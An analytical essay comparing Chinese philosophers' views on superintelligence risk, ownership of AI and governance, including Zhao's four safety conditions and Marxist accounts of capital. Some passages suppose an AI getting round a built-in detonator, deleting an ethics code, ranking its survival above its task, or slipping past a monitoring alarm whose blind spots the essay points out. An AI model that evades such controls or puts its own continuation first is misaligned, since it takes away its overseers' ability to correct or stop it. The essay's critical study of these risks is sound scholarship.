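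Zhao argues that people should take superintelligence seriously, even without knowing that it is coming, because they would be risking extinction. Zhao considers that gamble irrational, since a species can't be replaced the way a failed tool can. In Zhao's view, even a benevolent superintelligence would rule humanity, and people would survive only by giving up sovereignty over their own existence.

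Zhao does not worry about machines that are merely better than people at something, since people build machines for that purpose. He expects even a robot with many skills to be just a new source of labour. He thinks a machine becomes dangerous when it has self-awareness and free will. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou explains that such a machine could reflect on its own system, change its programs and create new rules. Human language already allows something similar, because people can use a language to write its own dictionary and grammar. A machine that invented an equally universal language could use it to redefine every program.

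Zhao doubts that computers will reach this point just by improving. Some fish and viruses became almost perfect at what they do without becoming a higher kind of being. Zhao distinguishes such technical upgrades from an "existential upgrade", which turns something into a different kind of being. Zhao compares a computer to a formal system in mathematics, which doesn't reflect on itself until somebody like the logician Kurt Gödel makes it. Zhao predicts that a machine asked for the last digit of pi would calculate for ever, whereas a person would set the question aside.

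Today's chatbots reply that pi has no last digit, but Zhao allowed that an AI could do this if people had supplied the answer in advance. His position on creativity is harder to defend. He expected AI to answer questions such as the Riemann hypothesis one day, but classed this as computation because people had already contributed the thinking. That thinking had not produced a proof when Zhao wrote, so any AI that found one would be contributing something that people had not.

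Zhao also treats self-awareness and the power to change rules as if they came together. A computer worm can spread beyond its author's control without being aware of anything, and a much more capable program that rewrote its own code could be just as unaware. Zhao's claim that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness is therefore too optimistic. Qin objects that Zhao defines human self-awareness without showing how AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes testing whether a machine ranks its values consistently. For example, a machine that ranks its survival above its task, and its task above a user's approval, should also rank survival above approval. Observers could check this, but a program might pass without being aware of anything.

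Zhao sets out four safety conditions for living with superintelligence. First, energy must be almost unlimited, so that people and machines don't compete for it. Second, engineers must build in a "Gödelian" detonator, which destroys the AI if it tries to alter its own code or remove the detonator. Zhao calls this device a philosopher's fancy, and the third condition is to prepare for its failure. A self-reflecting AI might find a way round it, or an AI that everybody depended on might go wrong and destroy itself and much of civilisation. The fourth condition, the only one Zhao considers completely safe, is a ban on developing all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

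Zhao's conditions do not include teaching the machine human values. People disagree about values, so an AI that adopted one set would oppose everyone who held another, and Zhao expects a superintelligence to delete an ethical code that served only human interests. Zhao would prefer a mind without desires or values, and recalls the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who stopped being a threat to the gods only when he became a Buddha. This preference does not fit well with the expectation that a superintelligence would delete the code, since it would do so because it had interests of its own, and a mind without desires would have none.

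Changing who owns AI might ease some of Zhao's worries but not others. Zhao worries about capital, and about a privileged class that uses technology to live for ever and keeps it from everyone else. Zhao even thinks that wars over longer life and higher intelligence might destroy humanity before any superintelligence does. But power and status are valuable only because other people lack them, so no system of ownership can share them equally. Zhao expects AI to cause temporary unemployment but a lasting loss of the experience of work. If machines met every need, people would no longer need one another. Common ownership would not prevent this, and Xiao's communism, in which AI replaces people at work, might hasten it. Xiao would answer that people with free time can still study and play together. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?*, which introduces an essay by Zhao to English readers, notes that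 Zhao thinks Marx failed to predict high technology.

Competition between states is harder for Xiao to answer. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. If neither builds it, each gains 3. If only one builds it, that country gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both build it, each gains 1. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and gain 1 instead of 3. Public ownership of AI in both countries would not change these payoffs.

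Zhao's remedy is a *tianxia* system, a world constitution that would leave no outsiders to compete with and would put reducing mutual harm before increasing one's own gain. Such a system would remove the dilemma and could enforce the ban. But Zhao admits that nobody has yet invented a politics that makes humanity act rationally as a whole. The remedy also requires countries to agree on a world constitution before they could ban the technology, which is unlikely if they cannot agree on the ban itself.

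### Duan Weiwen on rules that people can revise

Duan looks for measures that existing institutions could take. In *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, Duan (2025) attributes the risks of AI and the life sciences to the structure of the "sociotechnical system", meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. For example, a hospital's diagnostic AI may harm patients because the software is wrong, because managers have dismissed the staff who checked it, or because the law makes nobody responsible for its mistakes. Xiao also blames a structure, but one that depends on ownership. In the hospital example, a new owner might rehire the staff and leave the other faults in place.

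Duan regards ethical norms as "provisional working assumptions" that the groups concerned keep updating. The 2025 paper proposes ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry, ethical and legal thresholds, open governance, better public understanding of the ethics of science, and proportionality, the principle that restrictions should match the risk. Duan thinks this leaves room for innovation because people's perception of risk can change.

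Provisional rules work well when harm appears early and people can repair it. They are a poor answer to Zhao's gamble, because nobody can correct a rule after a disaster that kills everyone. It is also unclear how much restriction is proportionate to a small chance of extinction. Duan's boundaries for scientific inquiry could include a permanent ban, but that is hard to reconcile with the idea that norms are provisional.

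In *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* (2024), on the road to general AI and the plasticity of human intelligence, Duan wrote that large language models had brought AI close to human level and made general AI more attainable. Duan advised people to ask how they could make their own intelligence more adaptable, instead of only fearing harm from AI. This is close to Xiao's hope, in the same year, that people and models would develop together. The advice would be less helpful if machines improved faster than people could adapt.

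Duan was one of nine expert advisers to the Fudan report on superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance listed a separate writing team of twelve, led by Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University, when it announced the report in 2026. The report is evidence of what Yang's team thinks, and its claims cannot safely be attributed to Duan.

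### Yang Qingfeng on a break in development

In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) rejects the common idea that narrow AI, which does one job, develops continuously into general AI and then superintelligence. Yang finds three breaks: a tool becomes an agent, the agent becomes a subject that has knowledge, and superintelligence then changes what it means for people to exist. Yang adds that people who call AI an auxiliary tool under human leadership are describing how things ought to be, not how they are. The same criticism applies to Xiao's confidence that people will always remain subjects.

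Yang's evidence includes RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot-control model trained on robot movements and on images and text from the internet. It could interpret commands that were not in its robot training data and work out which object might serve as a makeshift hammer. Yang sees a degree of subjectivity in this. But engineers gave RT-2 these abilities by adding robot data to an existing kind of model, which looks like continuous development. Choosing a makeshift hammer also does not require self-awareness.

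Yang replies directly to Zhao and thinks Zhao's detonator could fail. Yang would prefer a superintelligence so devoted to humanity as its highest purpose that it would shut itself down when people wanted it to. Zhao gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be so loyal. Yang also objects that Zhao's phrase "upgrade of being" suggests continuity, and proposes "leap of being", after the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's leap of faith. They disagree here mostly about a word, since Zhao already distinguishes an existential upgrade from gradual improvement. Yang then suggests that people may have no choice but to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. If nobody can check whether a machine deserves trust, that seems a better reason not to build it than to trust it.

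In the 2026 report, Yang and colleagues replace this trust with a contract. They want AI to watch for signs of moral conflict, suspend any decision it cannot resolve, and refer that decision to a human committee. In their example, an AI must enter a home to save someone and must also stay out to protect privacy. It marks the demand as both true and false, stops, and writes the committee an explanation, but the person in the home may not be able to wait for an answer.

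The report's alarm also measures surprise more than moral conflict. For each new word, or piece of a word, the system measures how much worse its prediction is than a reference model's. It adds up these gaps and triggers a review when the total passes a threshold, which is 0.5 in the sample code. With an average gap of 0.01, a harmless conversation would set off the alarm after about 50 words. The alarm might also miss a familiar kind of cruelty because it is easy to predict.

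### The test of public ownership

Yang replies to Zhao, but Xiao's 2019 and 2024 papers in *Studies on Marxism* cite neither Zhao nor Duan. A reader can see how the three disagree only by comparing their separate writings. They would differ, for example, over a public laboratory, without shareholders, that is ready to train a model which may be able to rewrite its own goals. Xiao's 2019 argument implies that the main source of danger is absent. Zhao would forbid the training because he thinks the danger lies in what the model could become. Duan's approach would require the laboratory to meet ethical and legal thresholds, which the people concerned would revise as they learned more.

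All three want to protect human standing, but they understand it differently. Xiao wants people to remain the ones who know and the purpose of technology. Zhao wants humanity to keep control of its own existence, and Duan wants human intelligence to go on developing alongside AI. Someone with an AI tutor might develop in Duan's sense while leaving more and more judgements to the tutor, which would worry Xiao.

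Ownership matters even to the danger Zhao describes, because it affects who builds such a model and how fast. A company that fears losing its market has a reason to skip tests, which supports Xiao's criticism of the profit motive. A public laboratory could wait if its government let it, but that government may be racing another country.

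## Marxist accounts of AI risk and governance, and Xiao's influence on them

Chinese Marxists who write about the risks of AI often argue that AI serves the purposes people give it, because people make it. In their view, the system of production determines who owns AI and what those owners want from it. They conclude that ethical rules cannot make AI safe while private owners use it for profit, so society must also change who owns AI and what it is for.

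Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, gives the clearest version, calling AI "machine 2.0" and arguing that it cannot rule people because it is incapable of practice, the Marxist term for the purposeful activity by which people change the world. People who build a house have it in mind before they start, can design one that has never existed, and know what they are doing. Yuan thinks a program only carries out instructions; AlphaGo, for example, did not know it was playing Go.

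Yuan argues that the system of production shapes the use of AI through ownership and the values that go with it. Under capitalism, both direct AI towards profit. Yuan expects mass unemployment, a trade in private data, wars with intelligent weapons, and a rich minority that upgrades its bodies and genes. Under socialism, people might still use AI to attack one another in private disputes, but Yuan considers such risks controllable and no threat to human survival.

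Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, explains in more detail how ownership causes harm. Liu argues that unemployment would be harmless if people still had an income. The unemployed have none because employers hire only workers who produce surplus value, and because employers benefit from a reserve of unemployed people who hold wages down and are available when business recovers. Liu adds that owners of AI would keep wages low, even though they need customers, because each employer treats its own workers as a cost and hopes to sell to other employers' workers.

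Liu adds that AI will make private ownership unnecessary. He argues that slave owners, landlords and factory owners each controlled something scarce, whereas AI will make goods abundant, and science is not scarce because everyone can use the same discovery. Everyone may be able to use the same algorithm, but the equipment that runs it is scarce. Wang Xingfu (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, notes that the American company xAI used 200,000 Nvidia chips for its Grok 3 model. Few organisations can afford that many, and a society that owned them in common would still have to decide who could use them. Liu borrows the British writer Calum Chace's proposal to manage collective property without concentrating power by using a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. A blockchain can record a decision about the chips, but people still have to agree on how to make that decision.

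### Rules and value alignment

Yuan and Liu say little about rules for AI, since they expect a change of ownership to remove the main dangers. Wang Yaqi (2026), in *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, also blames capital but wants rules too. She points out that the machinery Marx described had almost nothing to do with mental activity, so one cannot infer the properties of AI from it. This usefully corrects Xiao's analogy between that machinery and AI. She also thinks people now worry less about losing their jobs to AI than about losing control of it.

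Wang Yaqi therefore proposes legal and ethical requirements from the design stage onwards, ethics reviews, and a halt to AI that poses unacceptable risks. She considers it urgent to turn the principle of value alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) into engineering standards that people can check. She believes China is well placed to do this because its system combines markets with state strategy and puts the people first.

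China's official principles are closer to this part of her argument than to Yuan's. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, describes the ethical norms that a national expert committee issued in 2021. Their six requirements are human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability, and better ethical education. None concerns ownership, so a private company could meet them as well as a state laboratory could.

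Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, doubts that value alignment can succeed without political agreement on how to develop AI. He argues that without such agreement, even a working technical method would have no political guarantee. Two laboratories could both know how to make a model follow human values and still build models that follow opposite ones. He would rather improve the uses of existing AI than pursue general AI or superintelligence, and he makes human survival and dignity an absolute limit on development. This limit would also constrain publicly owned laboratories, which a change of ownership alone would not do.

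Wang Xingfu connects it with socialism through the dispute between effective accelerationists and effective altruists, which he sees as "in a certain sense" a contest between capitalism and socialism. Effective accelerationists want as few restrictions on technology as possible. Effective altruists, as he describes them, put safety first and have even called for a pause in training more powerful models. The comparison is strained, because most effective altruists who support a pause don't ask for public ownership.

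His worry about political power challenges the common argument more. He writes that even the most brutal order can change as long as rulers die, nature distributes intelligence by chance, and people talk to one another. He fears that politicians and technology magnates could use AI to rule more cruelly than before. Public ownership would take AI away from the magnates but could give the politicians more of it.

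Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, criticise value alignment without relying on Marx. They think it wrongly treats people as the only subjects, AI as a neutral tool, and control as something that engineers can simply build in. They cite a 2025 experiment in which a model that seemed well aligned behaved badly on many unrelated subjects after further training on a narrow coding task.

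Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue are mainly concerned with "reverse value alignment", in which people adapt to AI. In their account, it begins when a model or its maker gives a false impression of good values. People come to rely on the model, phrase their questions and even their thoughts to suit it, and eventually prefer whatever resembles it. Xiao made a related complaint in 2019 about people having to adapt to ticket gates. But changing how one phrases a question is not the same as changing one's values. Someone who types keywords into a library catalogue doesn't necessarily come to prefer keywords to sentences. Sun and Wang would need to show that people's moral judgements shift after long use of a model, and they cite no study that does.

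They propose to treat people and AI as two subjects and to give AI a limited life, as people have. Engineers would cap a model's abilities, computing power and social influence, and its performance would decline over time until it stopped working. This could limit how long a faulty model does harm, though an operator could restart it from a saved copy. The proposal would apply equally to public and private models, which makes sense if the danger comes from relying on AI rather than from paying for it.

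### Private platforms in a socialist country

Xiao's example of an algorithm that pushes food-delivery riders to work ever faster comes from a paper about capitalism, but Chinese readers know the practice from their own cities, where private companies such as Meituan run the platforms. Either part of China's economy is capitalist in the relevant sense, or the same algorithm is less exploitative in a socialist country.

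Liu Haijun's argument about unemployment has the same problem. Liu blames capitalist private ownership for AI's threat to jobs but, to show how large that threat is, cites a Chinese estimate that AI will affect about 77 per cent of China's workers within twenty years.

Yu, whose defence of the labour theory of value allowed for an economy without workers, offers the fullest reply. Yu accepts that private capital plays an important part in China at its present stage of socialism, but says the state should use capital's "civilised" side and restrain its "savage" side by law. Yu argues that capital in a capitalist country can become so strong that no power stands above it, whereas in China public ownership remains the mainstay of the economy and the system ensures that capital serves people. Yu concludes that technology will not displace people in China, however advanced it becomes.

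This reply changes the original argument. If the law can restrain a private platform, changing its owner is not the only way to protect its riders. A regulator could forbid the platform to shorten delivery times when riders speed up. Yu would have to show that governments in capitalist countries cannot enforce such a rule because capital controls them, and that China's government can and does. One could test this by comparing riders' hours, pay and accidents under similar platforms in several countries. Yu makes no such comparison, so the promise that AI will not push people out lacks that evidence.

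Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, argues in his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy* that AI destroys jobs without creating many others. He contrasts this with industrial machines, which replaced old jobs with new ones, as when coachmen gave way to a larger number of drivers. He predicts that robots will even make and repair other robots. Di expects AI to destroy jobs in China as well as in the United States, and thinks that Chinese AI will mainly displace science and engineering graduates.

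Employment would then become a privilege, and most people would contribute to society mainly by consuming. Marx expected a society of abundance to distribute goods according to need, but Di predicts "distribution according to disruption", in which the groups that most alarm the rulers get the largest benefits.

Di also argues that AI divides people into those who control it and those it controls, and proposes the distance between the two groups as a test of whether a country is really socialist. Yuan reasons in the opposite direction and concludes from China's socialism that the country has fundamentally removed the major risks of AI. By Di's test, a country in which AI produced a small class of controllers would not be socialist. Yuan's claim that socialism prevents this outcome would then be true by definition, and it would not reassure Chinese workers until they had seen whether such a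 class emerged.

Di does not say how China should pass the test. Di admires a robot café that makes a thousand drinks a day while its human "manager" only restocks supplies, and urges the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, even at a loss. That policy might help China compete, but it would not narrow the gap between the café's owner and the people who used to make coffee.

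### Machines that escape control

The danger of people losing control of an AI system is even harder to explain by ownership. Xiao's 2021 paper mentions it only in a footnote about people's mixed feelings. They want stronger AI because current AI cannot do enough for them, but they fear that it would enslave them.

Liu argues that machines have no interests of their own and so cannot come into conflict with people, although people can use them to threaten one another. A machine would need a motive to enslave or kill, and Liu holds that motives require consciousness, which arises only in society. Liu adds that AI could beat people at chess but not tie a shoelace. Google DeepMind showed a robot tying shoelaces in 2024, but Liu's argument about motives does not depend on the shoelace example.

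It assumes that only a conscious being can pursue a goal against people's wishes. Wang Xingfu mentions a well-known thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity in the process. The machine could do this without being conscious if it had a badly chosen goal and great skill in pursuing it. A planning ministry that told an AI to maximise steel production could make the same mistake as a company that told one to maximise paperclip production.

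Yuan's argument has a similar gap. Yuan says that people who fear being ruled by AI secretly assume that it is human, but they need only assume that it is powerful and hard to stop. Yuan's claim that AI can never invent anything new has also become harder to defend. Wang Yaqi reports that the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for a fibrosis drug and design its molecule, and that the drug has reached phase 2 clinical trials.

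Liu is more convincing about the recklessness of owners who compete for profit, and cites the passage in *Capital* that says capital will commit any crime for a profit of 300 per cent. Liu goes too far in writing that the probability of losing control therefore tends towards infinity. Liu also claims that states would have no fundamental conflicts of interest without private ownership, but China and the Soviet Union had both nationalised their industry when their troops fought on the border in 1969.

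If a private laboratory in a hurry had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous model, and a public one with time to test it had a 4 per cent chance, changing the owner would be well worth doing, but the 4 per cent risk would remain. Reducing it further would require either better methods of control or a decision not to build the model. Wang Yaqi worries that nobody can follow how a system's knowledge grows during deep learning, a concern that applies to both laboratories. She and Wang Xingfu both keep the Marxist criticism of capital, but their proposals don't rely on it to solve this problem.

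### Who cites Xiao

These writers often reach conclusions close to Xiao's, but they may not have learned them from Xiao. Xiao, Yuan, Liu and Yu all quote from the same page of *Capital*, where Marx distinguishes machinery from its capitalist application. Replacing "machinery" with "AI" on that page produces much of their common argument. Xiao's paper on the intelligence paradox appeared in *Studies on Marxism* in July 2021, and Liu's paper on the paradoxes of AI appeared in the journal's next issue, a month later. Marx is a likelier source of the resemblance, since the gap is so short and Liu does not cite Xiao.

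CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, records citations between papers. A fair ranking of Xiao, Sun Weiping, Zhao and Duan would need CNKI citation counts for all four from the same date, for papers of similar age. It would also need to separate authors with the same name. A search for 肖峰 can include papers by other people called Xiao Feng, but limiting it to one university would miss some of the philosopher's work, because Xiao has published from at least four institutions.

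Reference lists cannot replace such counts, but they do show what an author used a source for. Six freely available Marxist papers cite the four philosophers as follows:

| Paper | Xiao | Sun Weiping | Zhao | Duan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, 2021 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Liu Haijun, 2021 | no | yes | no | no |
| Wang Shuixing, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wang Xingfu, 2025 | no | no | no | no |
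| Yu, 2025 | no | no | yes | no |
| Wang Yaqi, 2026 | no | yes | yes | no |

These six papers are a small convenience sample. Di Toro found 151 articles on AI ethics in CNKI for the first half of 2025 alone, and a different six might give a different result. Wang Xingfu's paper does not mention Xiao, but this means little because it is a round-table contribution with only four notes. Yuan submitted the 2021 paper in October 2020 and could not have cited Xiao's paper on the intelligence paradox.

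Only one paper cites Xiao, and it cites him on the benefits of information technology rather than the criticism of capitalism. Wang Shuixing, who argues in it that AI confirms human nature, quotes Xiao's 2017 book *哲学视域中的信息技术* on benefits that include higher productivity, more free time and a wider choice of goods and culture. Xiao gave Wang's school at Jiangxi Normal University as his affiliation on the 2021 paper, so Wang was also citing a colleague.

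Citations of Sun Weiping and Zhao do not amount to agreement either. Wang Shuixing cites Sun's article on the "new alienation" to reject it, while Yuan cites Sun for the observation that AI can take over dull and dangerous work. Yuan and Wang Yaqi both cite Zhao as an example of pessimism about AI, and Wang Shuixing cites Zhao on democracy.

The use of Xiao's own concepts would be better evidence of influence than the general argument that capitalism is to blame for the harms of AI. None of the six papers uses the term "intelligence paradox". Stronger evidence would be a paper that cited Xiao's "extension of the production line" to explain the profits of automated factories.
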